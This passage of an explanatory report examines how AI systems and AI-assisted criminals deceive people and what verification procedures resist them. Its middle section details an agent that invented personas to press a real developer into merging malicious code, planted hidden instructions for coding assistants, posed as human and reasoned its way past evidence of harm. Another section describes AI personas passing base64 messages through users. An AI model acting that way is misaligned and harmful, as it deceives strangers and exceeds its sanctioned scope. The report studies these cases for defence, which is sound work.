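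The true number could be much lower or higher. OpenAI warns that its method produces false alarms, as a medical test for a rare disease does. Suppose one user in 1,000 is attached, and the method detects 80% of them but wrongly flags seven in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.15% of all users, nearly half of them wrongly. The method could also miss people, since someone who quietly relies on ChatGPT every evening might never write anything it detects. The figure also covers only one week, and different people may show signs in other weeks.

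Heavy chatbot use seems to go with attachment and worse outcomes. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations also had more emotional content, including pet names. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use harmed them.

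A Common Sense Media survey, cited in *Friend or Tool?* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. These figures don't measure trust, and many teenagers may use a companion for fun without believing much of what it tells them.

Asking people whether they trust AI wouldn't settle the matter either, because their answers can differ from their actions, as in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues. During the GPT-4o protest, one user warned OpenAI's chief executive that he was about to lose people's trust forever. By January most use of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the protesters left, but its other customers evidently stayed.

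Measuring what people let an AI do would be more informative. A company could count how many users give its assistant access to their bank accounts, or follow its advice after a friend has told them not to. These measures would still reflect convenience as well as trust, but they are closer to what a misaligned AI would exploit.

### People who publish for a chatbot persona

Some users have gone beyond defending a model and spent months spreading material that a chatbot wrote. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who came to believe they had "awakened" a persona, a character with its own name and style that the model adopts. Most of these cases began with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

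In the typical sequence Lopez describes, a user announces on Reddit that an AI has awakened, usually adding a long statement written by the persona. The pair then start a project together, such as campaigning for AI rights or founding an online community devoted to "Spiralism", a loosely defined mystical belief about AI consciousness. Many share "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others save "spores", descriptions detailed enough to recreate their own persona later or on another company's model. By the summer, some users were posting almost nothing they had written themselves.

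In one exchange, two personas switched to messages in base64, an encoding that people can't read without converting it. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. She decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence and preserving life, so they did no obvious harm. But if she is right, the users would have passed on other messages just as readily.

She collected the cases by hand, looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. The collection can't show how common such people are, because she had no sample of ordinary users for comparison and could see only those who posted in public. The cases may also look more alike than they are. She learned to recognise certain symbols as a sign of these personas, and searching for a pattern turns up more examples that fit it. Users also copied each other's prompts, which would make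 their chatbots produce similar texts.

It is also unclear whether the users or the AIs were leading. Many users wanted an awakening, and in the few full transcripts that Lopez found, they had often started with a seed from someone else. A few personas opposed Spiralism, and she thinks these were reflecting their users' opinions. The same could be true of many personas that supported it. She considers several other explanations, including a deliberate attempt by AI systems to gain followers. She thinks the behaviour most likely emerged without a plan and spread because it led people to reproduce it, much as a parasite spreads without intending to. *Persona Parasitology* examines what this comparison would predict.

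A commenter on the essay offers a simpler explanation: the users were trying to help. If someone believes that a thinking being is trapped and in distress, it is natural to post strange texts on its behalf. Lopez agrees that altruism played a part but thinks many users were also drawn in because the AI made them feel important. A misaligned AI could use either motive without spending money.

The defences would differ, however. Facts about how chatbots work might persuade someone that her persona isn't in distress, although nobody can prove to her that no AI has feelings. Those facts would be less help to someone who enjoys being chosen. Lopez reports that users who recovered had most often caught the AI in a blatant lie, which suggests that they were still vigilant but needed an obvious lie to react to.

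The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to the removal of GPT-4o. If so, the developer's change to the model helped these users more than anyone's arguments did. But new cases kept appearing, and people who had saved their personas could take them elsewhere.

### People who work for AI agents

Lopez's users believed in what they were doing, but a paid worker can do a task without believing in it. The Taskrabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 during a 2023 safety test, and companies now sell much the same service. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian summary of a CNBC report, describes three firms whose AI assistants pass difficult tasks to people. One, Wajo, has people make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs.

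RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. An agent can search for workers, post a job, choose an applicant and arrange payment through software. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claims more than 787,000 profiles, and Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* puts the figure at over 800,000. Clubic also points out that the number of profiles doesn't show how many people have been paid.

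For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job listings in February. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 at the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman.

| | Mehta and Deshkumar, February | YeckehZaare, May |
|---|---|---|
| Listings collected | 303 | 981 |
| Cancelled listings | 50 | 531 |
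| Possible signs of an AI agent | 99 listings posted through software | 72 of 779 genuine tasks labelled as from an agent or bot |

Both studies identify agents by unreliable signs, since people can also use the software channels and agents can also use the ordinary website. RentAHuman's labels come from users or from the site, and YeckehZaare could not verify them. The 72 labelled tasks appeared under only 20 names. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says in iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* that people who run or use AI agents, rather than the agents themselves, post most of the jobs.

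There is even less evidence of completed work. As of February, requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these had no worker recorded. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. Four registered workers told the newspaper El País that no AI had ever hired them, according to iProfesional. A man in Budapest earned $70 for holding up a sign that said an AI had hired him, but the client was a human artist. The company claims more serious uses on its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, including an AI-managed laundromat.

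Two similar markets were nearly empty when YeckehZaare looked at them, so AI agents have not yet hired people on any large scale. Employers are scarce, but many people are willing to do the work. The 303 listings in February had attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. The earlier calculations were for an attacker who has to approach people one by one until somebody yields, whereas people on a job market come to the attacker.

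### Why a paid worker needs no persuading

A client on RentAHuman offered €9 to anyone who would walk in circles outside the town hall in Porto for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason, but a man did it. He needed to think that the task was harmless and that he would probably be paid, but he didn't have to feel any loyalty to the client or believe anything else about it.

The workers also had no good way to find out who was hiring them. In February the site's records listed the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every listing posted through software. But knowing that the employer is an AI might not change much, since many people signed up because they wanted to work for one.

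The client often learns more about the worker than the worker learns about the client. Clients asked for a photo as proof of the work in 37% of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare analysed, and asked workers to identify themselves in 31%. An agent that can't visit a place needs proof such as a photo before it pays. Photo requests were more common in tasks labelled as coming from agents, but those tasks were posted under so few names that the difference may not be real.

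Even if aligned systems had taken most of the paid work, a misaligned AI might still be able to hire people, because errands are cheap. The median price in February was $25 per worker. According to Clubic, RentAHuman adds an 18% commission for holding the payment until the work is done. That brings the cost to $29.50, so $10,000 would pay for about 340 errands.

Keeping the workers busy instead would be far more expensive. Aligned systems would have to spend $20 million an hour to occupy 800,000 people at $25 an hour. Many of those profiles are probably inactive, but the site is only one of many places to find workers. After finishing an errand for an honest client, a worker can take the next one from anyone.

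The marketplace may be able to recognize the larger plan behind a task even when the workers can't. One worker may photograph a side entrance and another may collect a parcel, and neither has a reason to worry. The marketplace can see both orders, at least if they come from the same account. Clubic reports that RentAHuman's terms make the client behind an agent responsible for the agent's actions. Investigators therefore have someone to question, provided that the client is real and the site has checked their identity.

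### Whether loyalty to one AI keeps another out

If attachment were exclusive, a person devoted to a benign chatbot would be harder for a harmful one to win over, even though trusting one AI does not generally leave less trust for another. The GPT-4o protest gives this idea some support. Lai found few posts about moving to another company's service. Some users believed their companion could exist only in that model. One said of his chatbot, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and an unfamiliar AI would have had trouble replacing that companion.

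It might have had less trouble pretending to be Rui. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to recreate GPT-4o before it disappeared. Lopez found that users often moved their personas to other companies' models, in many cases at the AI's suggestion. Someone who has just lost a companion and believes that the right text can bring it back may welcome any system that imitates it well, and her loyalty would then help the impostor.

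People also don't always limit themselves to one chatbot or persona. Lopez describes users with several personas at once. Even devoted users could be friendly towards a second system. In Lai's study, one protester who loved GPT-4o asked others not to hate GPT-5, and another wondered about getting used to Google's Gemini.

The less attached majority is vulnerable in a different way. Most ChatGPT users moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and later to GPT-5.2 as OpenAI changed the models. They may have liked the new ones, or may just have kept opening the same app. Either way, each new model started with users whom earlier models had attracted. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. If one of these models were misaligned, habit would make its users less likely to switch to a competitor and would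 not protect them from harm.

Loyalty also doesn't reliably go to the safer system. In OpenAI's tests on conversations that showed signs of emotional reliance, experts found that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". People still campaigned for GPT-4o, probably in part because of the warm, flattering style that worried its critics.

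An aligned AI is also at a disadvantage when competing for people's loyalty, because it should sometimes turn that loyalty down. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage people who rely on it emotionally to spend time with other people. The company estimates that an October 2025 update cut responses that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80%. But it also wants people to enjoy its product. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned a few weeks later that a new, friendlier version could increase unhealthy attachment.

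A developer could test whether attachment to a chatbot protects users. It could recruit people who use one chatbot heavily and similar people who don't, introduce both groups to an unfamiliar assistant, and have that assistant ask for something harmless, such as permission to read their calendar. If the heavy users refused more often, their attachment might be protecting them somewhat. The developer could then repeat the test with an assistant that copies the name and manner of the chatbot the heavy users are attached to.

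## Recorded cases of deception by AI agents and by people using AI

In July 2026, an AI agent in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made up several people and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. AISI disclosed the case on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* describes the case as the first time the institute had seen such clear real-world deception by an AI that nobody had specifically prompted to deceive.

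### The agent and the maintainer

AISI asked seven AI models to break into simulated computer networks across 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from carrying out cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden, and no monitor could block an action before it happened. Gooding adds in *UK Cyber Test* that a mistake in the instructions for the two most serious runs prohibited the intended way into the network. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets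 under these conditions. But AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, and agents in some other runs overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed.

In the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 searched the web for terms from the fictional network and found an unrelated developer's projects. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the simulated network would download one of them, a program called myNetwork. So it attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software to reach the people who install it. It submitted a bug fix containing hidden malicious code to the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

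Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. He had been looking for projects to help with after more than 20 failed internship applications, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). The agent denied his claim, then opened a second account, posing as a German engineer named Lena Brandt who had reviewed the code and found it clean. Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay Brandt's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

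Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and repeated his warning. The maintainer then rejected the update.

An AI adviser therefore helped someone resist an AI deceiver, even though the same company had made both. It is uncertain how much Claude helped, because Demir had been right before he consulted it and also tested the code himself. The isolated environment also protected him. Gooding reports that Demir's test briefly let the agent run commands inside it, but the agent couldn't get out or steal any passwords. This is a clear case of limiting, since Demir's safety didn't depend on judging the code correctly before he ran it.

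The maintainer's refusal mattered because the project accepted no code without approval. In a separate test that Anthropic disclosed a week earlier, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Nobody had to approve the package, and it ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. Human reviewers can be deceived, but of these two attacks, the one that needed a reviewer's approval did less damage.

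Demir could help because the argument took place in public. The agent also contacted people privately, through emails and five file transfers from invented senders, and a bystander like him couldn't have warned the recipients. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, some of these messages carried malicious downloads meant to steal the developers' GitHub credentials, so that the agent could approve its own code. AISI couldn't establish whether the recipients of the file transfers opened them.

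The case also tests the earlier assumption that one report ends a campaign. Demir's warning stopped the update, but the agent considered continuing under a new identity. In another run, GitHub suspended an agent's account, and the agent appealed while posing as a human. Agents also found and reused accounts and instructions that agents in other runs had left behind. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its security software flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI, which alone could switch off the agents, then shut down every run within an hour.

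### Whether the agent knew that the people were real

AISI said in August that it could not tell how far the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In its written reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations based on simulated replays of the incident.

Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued to attack in every replay, even with 16 edits. When the researchers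 also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Asking an agent whether an act is harmful is therefore a poor way to predict whether the agent will do it. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

The researchers also asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and looked for plainly invalid arguments in their answers. Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although real programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task, but they warn that their evidence comes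 largely from the model's own words, which they can't verify. The incident is strong evidence that an AI can deceive strangers without instructions to do so, but much weaker evidence about why it does.

Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing of a warning matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that an explicit warning added to the agent's notes beforehand cut the chance of an attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the agent stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted clear evidence that the developers were real. A maintainer who told the agent they were a real person and asked it to stop would probably have had very little effect.

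Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether other models would do the same by putting eight of them through 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a legitimate target and a summary of its failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
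|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back for practical reasons might attack when the obstacles are smaller. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt, since in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

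### XZ Utils and the patient deceiver

Mythos 5 tried to win over a maintainer in less than two days, while whoever attacked XZ Utils took more than two years. XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public messages. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to Collin, the maintainer of xz. The next year, accounts with hardly any other history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions. A version released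 in February 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its makers run commands on a great many servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance about a month later. He was measuring the speed of database software when he noticed that logins to his test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies rely on. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

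Both attackers used invented people to pressure a maintainer, and in both cases an outsider warned others. But Demir had malicious code to examine on the day he became suspicious, whereas Collin had seen only good work from Jia Tan, so Collin's trust was reasonable.

An aligned AI might have helped most at the beginning, when Collin was overworked. If it had reviewed contributions and answered users' emails, he might not have needed a second maintainer. This comes closer to occupying than anything else in these cases, because the AI could have done the work that Jia Tan offered to do, even though it couldn't have used up Collin's trust. Jia Tan could still have sent improvements, but would have had much less reason to expect control of the project.

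When the complaints arrived, an AI adviser could have pointed out that the accounts behind them had almost no history. That might have helped a tired man say no, but it wouldn't have proved anything, because new accounts are common and the complaints were true.

An adviser would have had nothing to warn about during Jia Tan's long period of honest work. If Collin had asked it to judge him by his record, it would probably have recommended promoting him. Judging by record would also fail to catch an AI adviser that answers 3,000 questions honestly while waiting for one that matters.

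The backdoor itself gave defenders more evidence. Part of it appeared only in the packaged version that Linux distributors downloaded, not in the public source code. An AI that compared the two for every release might have found the difference, although ordinary software can make that comparison too. Freund happened to notice the delay that exposed the backdoor while measuring something else. After the release, aligned systems could have checked for such delays continuously on thousands of machines and investigated any they couldn't explain.

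But attackers can also target a maintainer's AI assistant. In the AISI incident, the agent hid an instruction in a GitHub post that told coding assistants to download and run a script. Human readers wouldn't see the instruction, but the assistants would. The agent also left a fake message for the next AI, saying that the agent's code had been approved and only needed merging. If an exhausted maintainer hands all reviewing to an assistant, the attacker no longer has to persuade a person.

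### People who use AI to deceive

Most recorded AI deception involves people using AI to get money. The best-known case happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup. Hong Kong police said an employee received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

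The employee was right to be suspicious, but he tested his suspicion using evidence the criminals had supplied. Several familiar faces seemed to confirm the request, just as Lena Brandt seemed to confirm that the code was clean. He finally exposed the fraud by contacting head office separately, which he could have done with one phone call before the first transfer.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how much AI helps an ordinary criminal, which a single spectacular fraud can't show. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* describes their system, which used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to research people online and send them spear phishing emails, deceptive messages written for a particular person. They divided 101 participants into four groups, according to who or what wrote their email.

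| Who wrote the email | Participants who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for AI alone could be anywhere from roughly a third to three-quarters, so the study doesn't prove that AI equalled the experts. The gap between the personal emails and the generic one is too large to plausibly be due to chance. An expert has to research each new victim, but the AI can do this for thousands of people at little extra cost. The study used models from 2024, so its results probably understate what current models could do without safeguards.

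Reuters ran a more realistic test in 2025 with Heiding's help. Its reporters got several leading chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people, then sent a selection to 108 volunteers in California. About 11% clicked, roughly a fifth of the rate in Heiding's study. The emails may explain the difference better than the recipients' age does. Those in the Reuters test were not based on research into each recipient, and the phishing exercises at UCSD Health showed that an email's subject can change the click rate many times over. Neither study asked anyone to hand over money, so both measured only the first step of a fraud.

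Heiding and colleagues also used the models to detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 97% of the phishing emails they gave it and raised no false alarms, but the collection was small, so false alarms could still be a problem in a real inbox. The result shows that the models were good at recognising deceptive emails as well as writing them.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints for 2024. Reported losses were $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. About $2.8 billion of this came from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. These totals don't show how much AI contributed, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the email, and the criminals could often have succeeded without AI.

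### Estimating how often it happens

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs in the AISI test. AISI could calculate this rate because it reviewed full records of all 122 runs (212,840 messages), including those in which nothing went wrong. Few case reports have such a complete count. But the test used a hard hacking task with open internet access and no filters, and the runs weren't fully independent because some agents built on what others had left behind. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model deceives people in ordinary use. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

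A much larger search suggests that severe incidents are rare. After Mythos 5 and other Claude models attacked real systems during Anthropic's evaluations, the company scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. It would miss any incident that Claude mistook for acceptable behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have overlooked Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because Mythos 5's false reasoning made its actions look justified.

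Public records are much less complete, partly because people seldom report an approach they refused. If one approach in 1,000 succeeds, and a database includes every success but only 1% of the refusals, then for every 100,000 approaches it would contain 100 successes and 999 refusals. The success rate in the database would be about 9%, roughly 90 times the true rate.

Victims also often stay silent or never learn that someone deceived them. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $1.9 billion in fraud losses from people aged 60 and over in 2023, but estimated that the true figure could be as high as $61.5 billion. These missing reports make the total harm look too small, and persuasion looks more successful than it is because records also omit people who refused. Nobody knows how large either error is for deception by AI agents.

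Incident databases can misrecord even well-documented cases. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly names a British government lab as the AI's developer. The lab was testing Anthropic's model. Anyone counting incidents by developer from such entries would blame the wrong organisation.

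Demir's warning is on record because he posted it publicly, the agent argued with him, and AISI had kept its logs. If the maintainer had ignored an odd request from a stranger, the defence would have worked just as well, but hardly anyone would have heard of it.

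## Verification procedures and what organisational records show

A verification procedure requires something that an attacker doesn't get by convincing one person, such as an answer on another phone line, a colleague's consent or a signature from a device. Suppose an attacker convinces a payments clerk that her finance director wants her to send £200,000 to a new supplier tonight. If the company's bank won't release the money until a second employee approves it, the payment doesn't depend on the clerk's judgement alone, even though she may be as easy to fool as before.

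### Checking who is asking

The simplest procedure is a call-back, in which the clerk hangs up and phones the director on a number the company already has, as Arup's employee could have done before paying. The call shows only that whoever answers that number confirms the request, and an attacker may have taken over or replaced the number. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, describes how thieves trick a phone company into moving a victim's number to another SIM card or device. An attacker could also trick someone in human resources into entering a false number in the staff directory a week before making the request, so a change of phone number needs checking as carefully as a payment. Even if the real director answers, he may confirm the request because someone has deceived him.

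Families can agree on a password in person and ask for it when a frightened caller wants money. An AI can copy a daughter's voice from a video without learning the password. But a correct answer shows only that the caller knows the password, and a grandfather might give it away if the caller asks whether he still remembers it. A real daughter who has just crashed her car might also forget it. The family then needs another check, and calling her own phone is a good one.

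### Two approvers who make the same mistake

How much a second approval helps depends on whether the two approvers make mistakes independently. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling each of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of fooling both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one request in 400.

In practice their mistakes are often related. Both may read the same forged invoice, or the second may see the first one's signature and assume that she checked. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the two people always make the same ones. If each has probability p of making a mistake, the probability that both do is

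p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term is the result for independent approvers, and the second adds the effect of the correlation between them. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.3, the total is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%.

| Correlation between the approvers' mistakes | Chance of fooling both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.3, an attacker who has fooled the first approver has about a one-in-three chance with the second, instead of one in 20. Two approvers are still better than one, but the company gets much less protection than it may think.

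Sharing an AI adviser can make each approver more reliable but the pair less reliable, because both are likely to repeat the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the adviser wrongly clears 2% of fraudulent requests and flags the rest. Both approvers accept whatever it clears, and each independently overlooks 1% of the flags. Each approver then misses about 3% of fraudulent requests, down from 5% without the adviser. But both miss the same request about 2% of the time, eight times as often as two independent approvers with no adviser.

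A misaligned AI adviser could do more damage by choosing which requests to clear, and a second adviser may share the first one's mistakes. Giving the two approvers different jobs seems safer. One could examine the invoice with the AI's help while the other phones the supplier without it.

### Making everyone wait

A delay gives other people time to object and the victim time to calm down or talk to someone, although it does not verify the request. Many of the reports in the 15-month phishing trial came quickly enough that holding payments for even an hour or two could let one employee's warning stop a payment by another. A delay also makes invented urgency much less useful to an attacker.

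Delaying a payment overnight helps less against a deception that lasts for months. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take as long as 18 months on average to report them. Someone who believes in an investment for that long will still believe in it the next day. For the riskiest payments, British banks therefore often have specialist staff talk to the customer, which they call "breaking the spell".

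Holding every payment would delay far more legitimate money than fraud. In the year after October 2024, British customers lost about £116 to these scams for every £1 million they sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system. A bank that held all transfers for a day would therefore delay about £8,600 for every pound of fraud. Frontier Economics reports that some banks have moved from simple thresholds based on the amount to rules that also consider the type of scam and the customer. These rules spare most honest customers a delay, but they leave more room for argument than a fixed threshold, and an attacker who learns how they work can try to make a payment look ordinary.

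### Keys, signatures and proof of personhood

A caller can ask someone to read out a password or the six-digit code on their phone. Security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, give the user nothing to read out, and neither do passkeys, which use a phone or laptop instead.

When someone registers a key with a website, the device creates a pair of numbers for that site alone, keeps one secret and gives the site the other. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret number. The browser makes sure the signature is for the site it is really connected to. If the user follows a link to an imitation of the site, the device has no matching key for that address and won't produce a signature that works on the real one. The user therefore can't let the attacker in this way, even if she believes the fake page is real.

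Requiring a registered device makes the sign-in system more secure, but it doesn't make the person using it any harder to deceive. A successful sign-in shows that someone with the registered device is at the genuine site, but not that the right person registered the device or that the user should be doing what they do next.

Signatures can also protect pictures and recordings. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard that lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The record includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows who vouched for the file and that it hasn't changed since. But the photographer may have staged the scene, and a screenshot usually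 loses the record. Most genuine pictures have no signature, so a missing one is poor evidence of fraud.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to show that an online account belongs to a real person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government, checks that each applicant is human and gives each one only one credential. The holder can use it to open an account, and cryptography prevents the website from learning her name or matching her account with those she has elsewhere. The site can still limit each person to one account.

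If GitHub had required credentials, such a limit would have made it harder for Mythos 5 to invent the engineer who vouched for its code. It would also stop one AI from posing as 10,000 worried citizens. But a credential doesn't show that its holder is honest, or that she wrote the messages sent from her account. Some people who sign up to run errands for AI agents would presumably also rent out their credentials. If the issuer gives each person only one credential, an attacker would still have to find and pay a new person for each account.

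### What happened when Google required security keys

Google began requiring all employees to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees since then. Employees had previously used one-time codes from an app, and an imitation website can collect such codes.

The record is impressive, but Google didn't say how many takeovers it had suffered before the change, and it had no comparison group without keys. The count also leaves out unnoticed takeovers. It is still reasonable to give the keys much of the credit because of how they work.

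Newer data cover far more people but include less evidence on security. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) combines figures from nine large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and PayPal, that belong to the alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standards. People completed 93% of the sign-ins they attempted with passkeys, compared with 63% of those they attempted with other methods. Passkey sign-ins took 8.5 seconds, compared with 31.2 for traditional multi-factor checks. Because this wasn't a trial, the people who chose passkeys may have had newer phones or been more comfortable with technology. The companies also had an interest in good results. The index gives no figures for phishing or stolen accounts.

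If the difference in speed is even partly real, passkeys are unusual among these procedures because they save the user time. Some companies also reported up to 81% fewer sign-in incidents at the help desk, which could improve security indirectly. A help desk that handles 20 resets a day instead of 100 has time to check each caller properly, and a false request may stand out more.

Criminals have found requests that a sign-in check doesn't cover. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a gang that phones employees while posing as IT support. The caller directs the employee to a real Salesforce page, where companies keep customer records, and persuades her to enter a code that connects an outside program. The program copies the company's data. A security key can't stop this, because the employee is who she claims to be and the page is real.

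In June 2025, the same gang got into one of Google's own Salesforce databases in a similar attack and took contact details for small and medium-sized businesses. Google hasn't said exactly how they got in. It advises other companies to let only a few trusted administrators connect new programs, which limits what a caller can get from anyone else. In another of the gang's attacks, the victim noticed and cut off access after losing about 10% of the data.

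### The UK's reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money by bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The rule gives firms a financial reason to introduce verification procedures.

Frontier Economics compared scams before and after the rule, mostly using April to December 2023 as the earlier period. It estimates that monthly losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year.

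| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses that firms reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses to scams paid abroad, which the rule doesn't cover | £21 million | £60 million |
| Yearly losses to scams paid to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), as summarised by Payment Expert (2026), seems to contradict this, showing that losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Much of the difference arises because UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counts a loss when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. If someone paid into a fake investment in early 2024, discovered the fraud in 2025 and had the claim closed that year, UK Finance would count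 the loss in 2025, although the payment came before the rule. UK Finance's total also includes payments by businesses and payments abroad.

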